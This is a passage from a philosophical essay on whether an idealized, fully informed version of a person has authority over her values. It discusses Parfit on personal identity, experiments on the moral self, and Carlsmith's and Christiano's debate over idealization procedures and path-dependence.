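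The parliament deals directly with disagreement among advisers by taking their conflicting views as its input. A comment on crazy88's post even claims that there can never be too many voices, and that the only limit is how many the available hardware can model. Ordinary voting also avoids the problem of scale in Hannah's scores, because each member only has to rank the options. Each member lives a single life and so doesn't need amnesia, which means Sobel's objections about distorted memories and madness do not apply directly to the parliament.

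Crazy88 and Muehlhauser admit that the "better off dead" objection still applies. The voting members are still extrapolated versions of the person, and if extrapolation has greatly improved them, they may all look down on the life she has now, a bias that voting would not correct.

They also see a difficulty in choosing the members. If most of the lives open to someone would drive her insane, a random selection would produce what they call "a vote by the mad". The same difficulty arises when the members are sane. Suppose sixty of a hundred simulated Hannahs become believers and forty don't, and each votes for the life she has come to value. The devout life wins, but the result reflects only how often Hannah's studies lead to faith under the conditions the designers chose to simulate. If the designers had started more of the simulations from her student days among skeptical friends, the vote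 might have gone the other way. Trading reduces the problem because a minority can obtain what it cares about most, but each group's size still affects its bargaining power.

Accurate simulations might themselves be beings to whom someone has moral responsibilities. The two authors raise this concern without resolving it.

The parliament also does not give anyone the point of view that Rosati described. If some lives can be judged only from experience, and living one prevents a person from living another without bias, then no member can compare her own life with all the others. The believing Hannah may have been an atheist, but she has never been a sixty-year-old who had been an atheist all her life. She and her opponents know each other's lives only from reports, much as Paul's human knows vampires only from what they say, and they may think those lives better or worse than they are.

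Crazy88 and Muehlhauser accept this and think it might defeat a theory that defines a person's good as whatever the parliament decides. They use the parliament only as evidence of what a person values, so they can tolerate some mistakes, though how many depends on the choice. If nearly every member, devout or secular, warns Hannah against a disastrous marriage, their agreement is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the outlook any one of them acquired. If they divide over the convent according to the lives they have led, counting their votes adds little to what she could have learned by talking to a nun and an atheist.

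## Whether the idealized self is the same person

The members of Hannah's parliament disagree about God, but crazy88 and Muehlhauser count them all as versions of Hannah. If some of them are other people who started out like her, polling them is closer to polling strangers. An adviser may not need to be the same person as the principal to have authority over her. But whether the adviser is the same person depends on what "same person" means, and English speakers use the phrase in at least three ways.

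### What "a different person" usually means

*Numerical identity* is the relation that each thing has only to itself. *Qualitative sameness* is likeness, which comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity, a poodle and a Great Dane are qualitatively the same in being dogs, and two poodles are probably more alike, but they are still two animals.

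The phrase "same person" can express either relation. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues contrast two remarks in *One—But Not the Same*. Someone may say that a friend back from a life-changing semester abroad isn't the same person he used to know, meaning that she has changed. The mother of identical twins may say that the man you saw on Wednesday isn't the same person you saw on Tuesday, meaning that they are two different men.

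*Narrative identity* concerns whether a person can tell her life as a coherent story that explains how she came to be who she is. Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, describes a go-getter who never made binding plans but becomes reliable and perhaps a bit boring after becoming a parent. The parent can describe this as a turning point in one story. Crone thinks telling such a story depends on a more basic awareness of oneself as a single agent who lasted through the change.

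When Hannah's friends say that she became a different person after her conversion, they almost certainly mean that she is qualitatively different, not that another woman has replaced her. Her narrative identity may be intact too, since she can explain how fifteen years of reading led her to faith. Even Saul, who changed abruptly, could tell his life as one story.

Crone makes a similar point about parenthood. A woman who has just had her first child might say that she had no idea how much it would change her outlook, using "I" for herself both before and after the change. Crone concludes that transformative experiences change a person's core personality and self-understanding but not her numerical identity. This fits Paul's remark that Marlantes came home from Vietnam as the same person but a new self. The argument from pronouns is not conclusive, because people may talk this way out of habit.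 But Crone also points out that anyone who thinks a transformed person is numerically new needs an independent account of what keeps a person the same over time, and Paul does not offer one.

Experiments support this reading of ordinary talk. In 2015, Kevin Tobia gave people a story based on Phineas Gage, the railroad worker who survived an iron spike through his head. In one version, a kind man becomes cruel after the accident. In the other, a cruel man becomes kind. Participants then read about Art, who thinks Phineas changed but is still the same man, and Bart, who thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is someone else. Participants leaned more toward Bart's view when Phineas became cruel than when he became kind.

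Schwenkler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 301 people and analyzed the answers of 268. On a scale from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart), the average was 3.32 when Phineas got worse and 2.65 when he got better. The researchers then asked, without using the phrase "same person", how many people the story described apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. About 93 percent answered "one" when he improved, and 92 percent when he got worse. Most participants also agreed, to the same degree in both versions, that the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn, where the story said Phineas grew up. So the direction of the change affected how much people agreed with Bart but not how many men they thought there were.

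### Links and chains

John Locke held that a later person is the same as an earlier one if she remembers the earlier one's thoughts and experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) retells Thomas Reid's objection. A ten-year-old boy steals apples. At forty, as an officer, he captures an enemy standard and remembers the apples. At eighty, as a general, he remembers the standard but not the apples. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Numerical identity cannot work like that, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

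The philosopher Derek Parfit dealt with such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by distinguishing two relations. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as memories, intentions and values, between a person at two times, and it comes in degrees. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so it can hold between two selves with few direct links. The general has little connectedness with the boy, but he is continuous with him through the officer.

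Parfit counts goals, beliefs and similarity of character, as well as memories, as links between a person's earlier and later selves, so a person can survive amnesia. A single link is not enough, so in the encyclopedia's example, someone who receives another person's memory of walking in Antarctica does not become that person.

The two relations can diverge during reflection. Suppose each step replaces 1 percent of the direct links that still join Hannah to the woman she was at the start. After n steps, 0.99ⁿ of the original links remain.

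| Steps | Direct links left to the starting self | Links between one step and the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 50% | 99% |
| 230 | 10% | 99% |
| 459 | 1% | 99% |

Half of the links are gone after 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50. Parfit suggested that connectedness is strong if a person has, from one day to the next, at least half the number of direct links that nearly every actual person has. Every neighboring pair in the table would easily pass such a test. Hannah at step 459 is therefore continuous with Hannah at the start, although only 1% of the direct links between them remain.

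If a step took three months, Hannah would reach the halfway point after about seventeen years. People also lose links without reflecting, as the general did, so reflection is responsible only for the loss beyond what she would have undergone anyway. The example also treats all links as equal, but Hannah would probably keep her sister's name to the end and might give up her atheism at step 40. She could therefore keep 50 percent of her links and still lose what she cared about most.

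### Two idealized selves of one person

Parfit came to think that identity is not what matters in survival. Savage (2023), in *What Matters in Survival*, explains the problem behind this view with a case in which Earth has become uninhabitable and people can reach Mars only by teletransporter. In 1 percent of trips, the machine produces two exact duplicates of the traveler instead of one, each with her whole psychology. They can't both be numerically identical to her, because they would then be identical to each other.

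Parfit therefore added a uniqueness condition: a later person is the same as an earlier one only if nobody else is continuous with the earlier one in the same way. On this rule, the duplicated traveler has not, strictly speaking, survived. But each duplicate remembers her life and takes up her plans, just as a single arrival would. It seems odd for her to fear this as she would fear death, when the only difference is that two people arrive instead of one. Parfit concluded that what matters to her is connectedness and continuity, which she has with both.

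An idealization procedure can branch in the same way. Suppose two equally good procedures differ only in the order of Hannah's reading, and one leads to a believer, B, and the other to an atheist, A. If a machine runs both, B and A cannot both be Hannah, because they would then be the same person, but B prays and A does not. By the uniqueness condition, neither is Hannah. If a technician had never started the program that produced A, B would have been Hannah, although B's advice would have been the same. Numerical identity therefore depends too much on outside facts to show whether an adviser speaks for the principal.

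If nobody runs either procedure and the two selves are only ways Hannah's life might go, then both the believer and the atheist could be Hannah in the same sense that she might have become a lawyer or a historian. She would have been Hannah either way, because only one of those lives would have happened. This reading removes the contradiction, but it gives no reason to prefer one adviser over the other.

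### What a procedure should preserve

Numerical identity alone is a weak requirement for a designer to impose. If the real Hannah studied for a century, nearly everyone would agree that she was the same woman throughout. Psychological continuity also permits too much. A drug could move her values a little each day toward whatever the designer liked, and each day would still be strongly connected to the next, because continuity depends on enough connections surviving each step, not on what replaces the rest.

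Connectedness is more restrictive, but requiring a minimum level of it would be hard to justify. With a minimum of 50 percent, Hannah would have to stop at step 69, no matter what she would learn at step 70. The rule would also count corrections as losses. When the woman who mistakes bleach for water learns what is in the glass, she loses a direct link with her earlier self, but nobody would want to preserve that link.

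The kind of psychological connection therefore matters more than the number. Railton's A+, the idealized version of A with unqualified cognitive powers, might remember A's childhood better than A does. If memory were what counted, A+ would be closer to A than A will be in old age. But people who doubt that an idealized self speaks for them usually fear that it will no longer care about their friends, projects or ideals, not that it will forget their childhood. The designer of an idealization procedure could treat beliefs and values differently, letting evidence overturn any factual belief but flagging each step that removes a value the principal regards as central. The flags would show the principal which central values the procedure removes, but not which values she ought to keep.

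Savage argues that even full continuity can leave out something that matters. Her first example is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives a person endless pleasant illusions. His psychology stays intact, but Savage thinks many people would see him as a mere imitation of the man he was. She attributes this to his loss of autonomy, since he can no longer form true beliefs about his surroundings and act on them. But someone could dislike the machine simply because life in it may be bad for him, and it can be bad for him only if he still exists.

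Her other example does not have this weakness. A person with a fatal brain disease can have her entire mind stored on a device too cold to move and communicate only through a screen. Or she can accept a compressed copy in a body cloned from her own, which would lose some memories and desires but keep the general shape of her psychology. Savage offers this choice as a reason to think that remaining a person who directs her own life matters, even if she loses some continuity. If she is right, a procedure that preserved every detail of Hannah's mind but left her unable to act on her own judgment would have lost something important.

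### Bodies, minds and concerns

Parfit's theory is only one account of what makes someone the same person. Eric Olson and other defenders of the biological view hold that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that organism does. They point out that each of us seems to have been a fetus, and could end up in a permanent vegetative state, with no psychological link between those stages and the present. But if surgeons moved a man's cerebrum into another body, most people would say that he went with it, since the recipient would have his memories and carry out his plans. On the biological view, he stays behind in the body without a cerebrum, and the recipient wrongly believes that he is that man. David DeGrazia, who defends the view, admits that this case is awkward for it. He thinks its poor fit with our practical concerns is much less of a problem "in the world as we know it", but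 designers of idealization procedures deliberately imagine conditions outside that world.

*Conativism about Personal Identity*, by Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, defends a third approach, in which being the same person depends partly on what the person cares about. In one example, Martha believes she would survive teletransportation, and Phyllida, who is attached to her body, believes she would not. They agree on every fact about the machine and on what the word "survive" means. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think both can be right. On this view, the psychological and physical relations between an earlier and a later person don't depend on what anyone wants, but a person's concerns determine which of those relations make a later person the same person as her.

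Braddon-Mitchell and Miller make what matters part of what it is to be the same person, because they think it should never be an open question whether someone ought to care about the person she will be. Parfit, by contrast, separated identity from what matters.

The three views give different results for Hannah:

| View | What makes a later person the same | Hannah after fifteen years of real study | A simulated Hannah, while the real one lives on |
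| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | The same living organism | The same | Someone else, if anyone |
| Psychological, with uniqueness | A unique chain of strong connectedness | The same | Someone else, because the real Hannah is continuous with her past too |
| Conative | A relation that the person cares about in the right way | Depends on her concerns | Depends on her concerns |

The conative view is attractive to anyone who thinks that a principal can disown an idealized self. If Hannah at thirty cares only about futures in which she keeps her independence of mind, and thinks that faith would end it, she may be right that the believer would not be her. But in Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's account, the relation has to matter to at least one of the two stages, and the believer may care deeply about her link with the young atheist, whose doubts she sees as the start of her own path to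 God. They would then be the same person relative to the believer but not relative to the atheist. The actual self and the idealized self would disagree about whether they are the same person because they care about different things, which is also why they disagree on other questions.

Hannah's concerns may also rest on mistakes. Perhaps she thinks that believers stop asking questions, and would feel closer to the believer if she learned that they don't. A defender of the conative view could appeal to the concerns she would have if informed, but that raises the original question of whether an informed version of Hannah is still Hannah.

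### An adviser who never exists

These theories relate a person at one time to a person at another, but Lonnie-Plus is not a later Lonnie. Lonnie never gains full knowledge of his body, and no series of events leads from him to Lonnie-Plus. Calling them the same person therefore cannot mean that one became the other.

Claims about Lonnie-Plus may be claims about Lonnie himself under different conditions. "If Lonnie knew why he felt ill, he would want clear liquids" is about Lonnie, as is "if Lonnie had stayed at home, he would feel well." On this reading, we don't have to discover that Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus are identical. But the condition has to describe something that could happen to Lonnie without ending him. Savage imagines a person who will inherit millions, but only after someone has turned her into a rabbit, which will not see the money as the fulfillment of anyone's hopes. Lonnie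 could learn one more medical fact and remain the same person. It is less clear that a human being could acquire unqualified powers of thought and still be the same person, and the answer depends on which theory of identity is correct.

The philosopher David Lewis suggested another way to understand such sentences. In his view, what might have happened to a person depends on what happens to her *counterparts*, who are numerically different people in other possible situations who resemble her closely enough in the respects that matter. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller discuss a similar theory about time, in which the person who will eat your breakfast tomorrow is your counterpart and not numerically identical to you.

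If the idealized self is a counterpart, then "the same person" means "similar enough for the purpose", and connectedness is a natural measure of similarity. Any informed counterpart who has Ron's pneumonia and his wish to recover can advise him on which medicine to take, even if their tastes in music differ. A counterpart who advises Hannah on the convent has to share far more with her, because the question is about the things on which they might differ. This fits the earlier cases, where the idealized self seems to be the same person whenever the advice is about means to an end. It also makes sameness a matter of degree, so an adviser can be similar enough to Hannah to warn her about a fraud but not similar enough to choose her religion.

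If a designer extrapolates Hannah step by step, we can ask how connected any two stages would have been, as well as how the finished ideal compares with the actual Hannah. If he simply assigns her ideal traits, we can make only the second comparison.

### What people treat as the core of a person

If likeness is what counts, someone has to decide which likenesses count most. In ordinary judgment, moral conscience fairly clearly counts most. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 people about Jim, who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. The effect of the surgery varied between versions of the story. Participants rated "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The averages were 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could not recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost his desires or his memories of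 his own life, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

In their second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, such as kleptomania or a taste for some kind of music. They rated how much this would change a person, from 0 percent (the same person as before) to 100 percent (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61 percent, personality traits 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Memories of time spent commuting were among the lowest of the 62 items. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful replication of the work in 2025. Strohminger (2018), in *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, suggests that people judge identity mainly to keep track of moral agents, and only secondarily to tell individuals apart.

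These results also concern likeness. In a second experiment, Schwenkler and colleagues retold Jim's story without implying that the patient had existed before the operation, saying, for example, that he "has no" conscience rather than that he lost it. The 171 remaining participants were again least willing to call the patient "still Jim" when he had no conscience, though the difference between the conscience and memory versions was not statistically significant. Yet 93 percent of those who read the no-conscience version counted one person in the story, compared with 86 percent when Jim was unchanged.

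The difficulty for idealization is that a procedure like Yudkowsky's might alter moral traits. In the pill study, removing a vice also counted as a large change, averaging 64 percent for "being a jerk", well above the average for losing memories. By this standard, Fred without his hatred of Steve is much less like the old Fred than Fred without his memories of a few years.

People may nevertheless think that such a change brings out who someone really is. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that people are more likely to see a change as an expression of someone's *true self*, the deepest and most essential part of him, when it is for the better than when it is for the worse. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. Each participant read twelve short descriptions of people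 whose behavior had changed. Four of the changes were good, four bad, and four neutral, such as a change in taste between cats and dogs. For each change, participants said whether the cause was the person's true self, his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or others), or neither.

On average, participants credited the true self with 2.72 of the four good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. In the story about a boss, though, 59 percent chose the true self when the boss changed for the worse and only 44 percent when the boss changed for the better. But when participants rated how true to himself each person was after the change, they gave higher ratings for good changes than for bad ones in all eight moral stories.

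A defender of idealization could argue that if moral improvement reveals a person, then a procedure that makes Fred kinder gives the verdict of the real Fred, whom hatred had obscured, and his plan to commit murder was never truly his. Strohminger et al. (2017) report that people across cultures see the true self as good and moral, both in themselves and in others. If so, Fred probably sees his own true self that way too.

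Lee and Feldman's other study counts against this argument. Participants read about four changes that conservatives would welcome, including one from atheism to religion, and four that liberals would welcome, including one from sexism to egalitarianism. They rated, on a nine-point scale, whether something deep within the person had always been calling him to change. Both groups gave higher ratings when the person moved toward their own views. Liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative ones 6.63. Newman, Bloom and Knobe had found the same pattern, though much weaker, in a smaller sample.

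Such judges would disagree about Hannah's conversion. Her parish would probably say that faith had brought out who she had always been, while her atheist friends would probably say that she had lost herself. Neither group would be reporting a fact about Hannah that the other had missed. The designers of an idealization procedure would have the same tendency. If they approved of the resulting self, they would be inclined to see it as the principal's own, and might mistake their agreement with it for evidence about the principal.

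The asymmetry could still be informative when the principal is the one judging. If Fred, before any change, regards his hatred as a distortion and his kindness as his own, then becoming kinder fits his present idea of who he is. That is a reason to count the change as his, but it depends on what he already values and would not apply to a man who was proud of hating Steve. Other people's judgments are more informative when they go against the judges' own preferences. If Hannah's atheist friends, who regret her conversion, still recognized her as the woman they had always known, their opinion would be better evidence than her parish's.

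## What gives an idealized self authority over the actual one

Hannah at thirty can at least understand what her sixty-year-old self believes, even if she thinks it false. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes an idealized self whose values the actual self cannot fully understand. Because he thinks no one with a human memory could possess full information, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe the world he would like to create, in which tiny mirror-like machines scatter light in intricate patterns that compute something for which Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, or abstract jazz, though probably not conscious.

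Joe can see the appeal of a world of puppies playing in the grass, which he could create instead. Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a mistake "of truly ridiculous severity". By stipulation, Joe would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe.

Joe might protest that galaxy Joe isn't him. Carlsmith doubts that this matters to someone who grounds value in idealized attitudes, since psychological continuity might be a sufficient link. But then something other than identity must justify Joe's deferring to galaxy Joe, because countless possible beings would have opinions about mirrors and puppies, and Joe has no reason to obey most of them. A defender of galaxy Joe could appeal to the link between the two, Joe's approval beforehand, galaxy Joe's approval afterwards, or the way Joe changed into galaxy Joe.

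### Descent from the actual person

Neither identity nor psychological continuity is enough to give an idealized self authority, because both can survive almost any gradual change, as with Hannah's 69 steps. Carlsmith asks what a dog would value if it had full information. Suppose engineers enlarge Fido's mind a little every day until it fills a galaxy. The enlarged mind remembers being Fido and has firm opinions about whether Fido's owner should have had him put down when he was old and ill. Carlsmith finds it strange to give those opinions much authority. It seems stranger still with ants, and with rocks the question seems as empty as asking whether you would be rotten if you were an egg.

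One can answer that human beings, unlike Fido, have views about what they would like to become. Fido never wished to be better informed, whereas Hannah wanted her opinions about the resurrection to be true, even if she started for polemical reasons. This answer is sensible, but it bases the idealized self's authority on Hannah's wish and no longer on her continuity with the person she becomes.

### Approval beforehand

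If Joe approves of the procedure before it begins, galaxy Joe resembles a delegate whose decisions bind Joe because Joe appointed him. Yudkowsky's clause about "the people we wished we were" also bases the idealized self's authority on the actual self's wishes. So does Carlsmith's example of Harriet, who has a sadistic desire to see a co-worker fail and wishes she didn't, so that an idealized Harriet without the desire is the person she wishes she were.

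Carlsmith asks why Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruel desire should defeat that desire, when both are desires she has. The question is easy to overlook because most of us are glad that the cruel desire loses. In an invented reverse case, Viktor feels tender toward his small son and wishes he did not, because his own father taught him that tenderness makes boys weak. A procedure that followed Viktor's wish would make him colder, and he could not object that it had failed to consult him.

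People also approve of bad idealization procedures. Some would lock in their present beliefs early and never become well informed. Others, in one of Carlsmith's hypothetical cases, would willingly look at a pattern of whirling pixels that reprograms everyone who sees it. If their approval settles which procedure is right, these people can't be mistaken about how to idealize themselves, though we want to say they are.

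Many people have no settled view about which idealization procedure to approve. Someone may be torn about how far to trust a general principle when it conflicts with her feelings about a particular case. Telling her to use the best procedure doesn't help, just as a committee that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by voting under the best rule. Someone who has a favorite procedure may change her mind on learning where it leads. If it would make her give up something she cherishes, she can accept that or take it as evidence against the procedure. Carlsmith thinks even an accurate forecast of the outcome leaves this choice open. In transformative cases, she approves the procedure before she can fully grasp what she is approving, so she has even more reason to keep the choice open.

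### Approval afterwards

The idealized self knows the outcome, which seems to make its approval worth more. Carlsmith tests this with a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. A woman who considers herself an altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. If she reads it, she will believe she learned a better way to live from it and be glad she read it. At present she regards it as something close to brainwashing.

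His second example is a machine that induces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. Carlsmith stipulates that these signals are the same kind that travel, good food and romantic love produce. A man who now values other things above pleasure would come out regarding time in the machine as the highest good. He would think he had finally learned how good an experience can be, while his friends would probably think he was addicted.

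The friends can't refute him just by pointing out that the machine changed his values, because travel and love change people's values too. Sobel's ice cream taster makes the case harder, because if people find out whether an option suits them by trying it, the man has done what Sobel recommends.

But the man's approval is weak evidence, because the procedure gave him the standard by which he approves. If procedure X leaves someone with values Y that she would not have pursued otherwise, then by the standard of Y she has an excellent reason to be glad of X, whatever Y is. Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap", since someone who could brainwash him into valuing only paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

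One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a safeguard in which several copies of a person would follow a risky line of thought in a locked room. A supervising copy would read their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test while saying they had encountered no dangerous idea. The test would catch copies who knew that something had gone wrong, but not the novel's readers, who could sincerely report that they had read an excellent book.

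Disapproval afterwards is more informative than approval. If someone leaves the machine wishing she had never entered it, even after it changed her tastes, the procedure has failed by its own standard. Requiring approval afterwards can therefore rule out some procedures, but the novel, the machine and the paperclip brainwashing would all pass.

### A path made only of legitimate changes

The natural complaint about the novel and the machine is that they change people by improper means. A defender of idealization could require every change to be legitimate, meaning that it comes through insight and not manipulation.

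Carlsmith discusses a test that came up in conversation with Carl Shulman, which is to ask whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince his audience of anything, the fact that he convinced them of this particular thing counts for little. But the test rules out too much, because people grow attached to their hometowns and families in the same way. They would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their love illegitimate. The test also rules out too little, because it permits the novel's influence, which depends on the book's content. Another book of the same length would not have turned its readers into egoists.

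Where an independent truth exists, we can often judge a method by its results. If an orator convinces people that two plus two is five, he has misled them. The idealizing subjectivist has no comparable check on values, because on his view the idealization procedure's output is what makes a value correct. He could borrow standards that work elsewhere. If scientists have done well by preferring simple theories, perhaps people should also prefer simple moral principles. Carlsmith asks why a standard justified by leading to truth should apply where, on this view, there is no independent truth to reach. For similar reasons, he asks why a person's calm judgments should count for more than her heated ones, or why her idealized self should have more empathy than she has.

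A defender might do better with rules about how others treat the person. Nobody may lie to her, she must hear the best case on each side, she must be free to stop at any time, and nobody who stands to gain from the result may choose what she reads. These rules would exclude many changes. If the altruist reads the novel together with its best critics and still becomes an egoist, it is harder to call her a victim. The rules reflect a high regard for independence of mind, which a monk who values obedience might not share. That may be acceptable, since most principals probably share it. But a sequence of changes can follow all the rules and still produce someone the original person rejects, and two such sequences can produce different selves.

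### How approval fails to carry along a chain

The LessWrong post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a case in which somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He would refuse any sum to become a murderer, but at 99 percent of his former reluctance he would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity. Suppose he accepts and decides on reflection that he would go as low as 95 percent. The Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares a little less about pacifism than the original did, and 90 percent does not seem so bad to him. If every Gandhi will accept a successor up to 5 points less reluctant than himself, the pills can eventually make him a murderer.

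The earlier row of paint samples showed that small differences can add up. Gandhi's case adds that the person judging the differences changes as well. Call the original self A and two later selves B and C, and suppose that A and B rate the prospect of being each of them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Being A | Being B | Being C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's ratings | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| B's ratings | 3 | 5 | 7 |

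A would rather become B than remain A, and B would rather become C than remain B. Yet A would much rather remain A than become C. Neither is inconsistent. If A and B shared the same ratings, with C at 7, B at 5 and A at 3, their two preferences would guarantee that A preferred becoming C to remaining A. The guarantee fails because A and B judge "better" by different standards.

Gandhi takes the pills for money, so a reader might think that the example depends on a bribe. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a chain without one, as a reason to distrust his own extrapolated volition:

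1. The first Armstrong wants to value other people more.
2. The second wants to be more altruistic still, so he makes himself perfectly altruistic toward humans and increases his concern for animals.
3. The third wonders why he should value humans more than animals.

Each successive Armstrong asks a question that a thoughtful person might ask, and many people would describe the first changes as moral progress. But the third Armstrong's question can be extended beyond animals. A later self could ask why he should value animals more than plants, and the next could ask the same about plants and stones. The first Armstrong only wanted to be kinder to people, and a successor who sacrificed people for stones would horrify him.

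*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* proposes that the original Gandhi commit in advance to taking only five pills, either by swearing an oath or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, he will want to move the limit to ten, but the prospect of breaking his oath or losing his possessions will stop him. For idealization, the equivalent would be a list of values that no later self may abandon. Such a list would have kept Gandhi a pacifist, but a slave owner's list might have kept him a slave owner, since he too would have chosen which of his convictions to protect.

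### Small steps, each ratifying the next

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a precise goal for an AI indirectly, by describing a process that would work out what the goal should be. He did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agrees that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" does not work as a definition of goodness. He defends it as a rule of thumb for people who are badly placed to work out what is good, for instance because they are busy preventing a catastrophe or competing with each other. They may be able to describe versions of themselves without those pressures whom they would trust more than their current selves, especially on how to idealize further. He accepts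 that a procedure's approval of itself is not enough, and hopes to avoid this problem with "baby steps", each of which ratifies the next.

People defer to a later self when they put off a decision until they have slept. A tired woman lets her rested self decide because, by the standards she has while tired, sleep improves her judgment. Gandhi has no comparable reason to trust the self who has taken the pill, since it weakens his pacifism without making him wiser about murder. He might accept becoming 95 percent as pacifist without wanting that later self to decide how much more pacifism to sell.

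This suggests a stricter condition than approval of each step. A must approve of becoming B and also trust B's judgment about the next step, becoming C. If both hold, A has some reason to accept C, because someone she trusts on the matter chose it. But her reason weakens as the chain grows longer. Suppose each step has a 98 percent chance of being sound by A's standards, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that no step has gone wrong after n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 percent after ten steps and 49 percent after thirty-five.

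The condition reduces the danger Armstrong describes but does not remove it. A man who wants to be more altruistic probably trusts a more altruistic man's opinion about altruism, so he would accept the early steps and perhaps the judgment that led to the later ones.

Christiano thinks the simple version of his method quickly loses its value once people have dealt with the most obviously broken and urgent things in their situation. After that they face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what is good. He also thinks that even the easy-looking steps depend on values. One person isn't a single coherent agent, and different ways of idealizing her could shift the balance between her conflicting desires, much as reforming a group can change who holds power in it. Carlsmith replied that it seemed reasonable to defer to a sequence of such steps, including on how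 to continue it. Neither has given Joe a reason to obey galaxy Joe, who stands at the end of a very long sequence that nobody has checked.

### The same facts in a different order

A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the route taken as well as on the inputs. Order makes no difference to an ideal reasoner who only weighs evidence. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a claim is true, then reads two independent reports. The first report is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, and the second is half as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Her final odds are 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, whichever report she reads first.

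Values need not behave this way. As an invented example, let a number from 0 to 1 measure how strongly a reader favors loyalty over fairness, and let her start at 0.5. A novel about friendship moves her halfway from her current position to 1, while a history of political corruption moves her halfway to 0.

| Order | Start | After the first book | After the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel, then history | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
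| History, then novel | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

She has read the same two books in both cases, but she ends up favoring fairness in one order and loyalty in the other. Rereading doesn't fix this. If she alternates between the books indefinitely, she ends up swinging between ⅓ after the history and ⅔ after the novel, so her values depend on where she stops. Real readers would presumably react less strongly each time, and a careful one might notice the effect and try to correct for it, but she would have to know what weight she would give loyalty if no book had distorted it.

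Accidents can shape people's convictions in ordinary life too. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met somebody else that year, he might have acquired different convictions. The choice of idealization procedure can also depend on accidents. Bob might design a parliament of his possible selves with one set of rules on a sunny day and another after a bad breakfast. His judgment about which rules represent him best may depend on such circumstances too.

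Perhaps the routes converge if the person thinks for long enough. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* rejects the claim that the traits we associate with evil would make a dictator or a scammer so bad at reflecting that his conclusions would be worse than those of an extrapolated non-human mammal chosen at random. But it allows that humans might diverge radically as they reflect and change themselves. In a later essay, Carlsmith doubts that people's common biology and similar upbringing are enough to make their values agree after reflection. The case for convergence is better within a single person, since all her possible selves start from the same brain and the same memories, but nobody has evidence about how far those selves would converge.

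Idealized selves may not need to agree on everything to have some authority. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can treat both as mistakes even if the selves disagree about much else. A verdict they all reach doesn't depend on the order in which he read things, which is a reason to trust it. They could still all be wrong. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. Where the selves disagree, none has authority just because it was reached by a legitimate path, because the others may have been too.

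### Idealized selves as advisers one may choose to heed

Carlsmith stops looking for a self whose verdict would settle what is valuable relative to him. He still imagines idealized selves, but treats them as advisers he can defer to as much or as little as he chooses. Most often he imagines a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, replay events under different conditions and take as long as it needs. He trusts it more because it is not much smarter than he is. If it advised him against something, he would be inclined to listen.

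He then lets the ghost copy and modify itself and found a civilization. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to its members, but his confidence falls as they become harder to understand. He thinks that by the end, deciding whether they are still right would be closer to creating a standard than to discovering one.

Carlsmith holds this view partly because the theory he began with is circular. If the right thing for a woman to do is whatever she would do with full information, then once she has full information, she can learn from the theory only that she should do whatever she would do, which is what she was trying to decide. At some point she has to choose without consulting a further self. Carlsmith uses Ruth Chang's terms "passive" for an ethics of conforming to an external standard and "active" for one in which a person's choices help to make the standard. When a friend worried that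 his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self, even if every procedure led to it.

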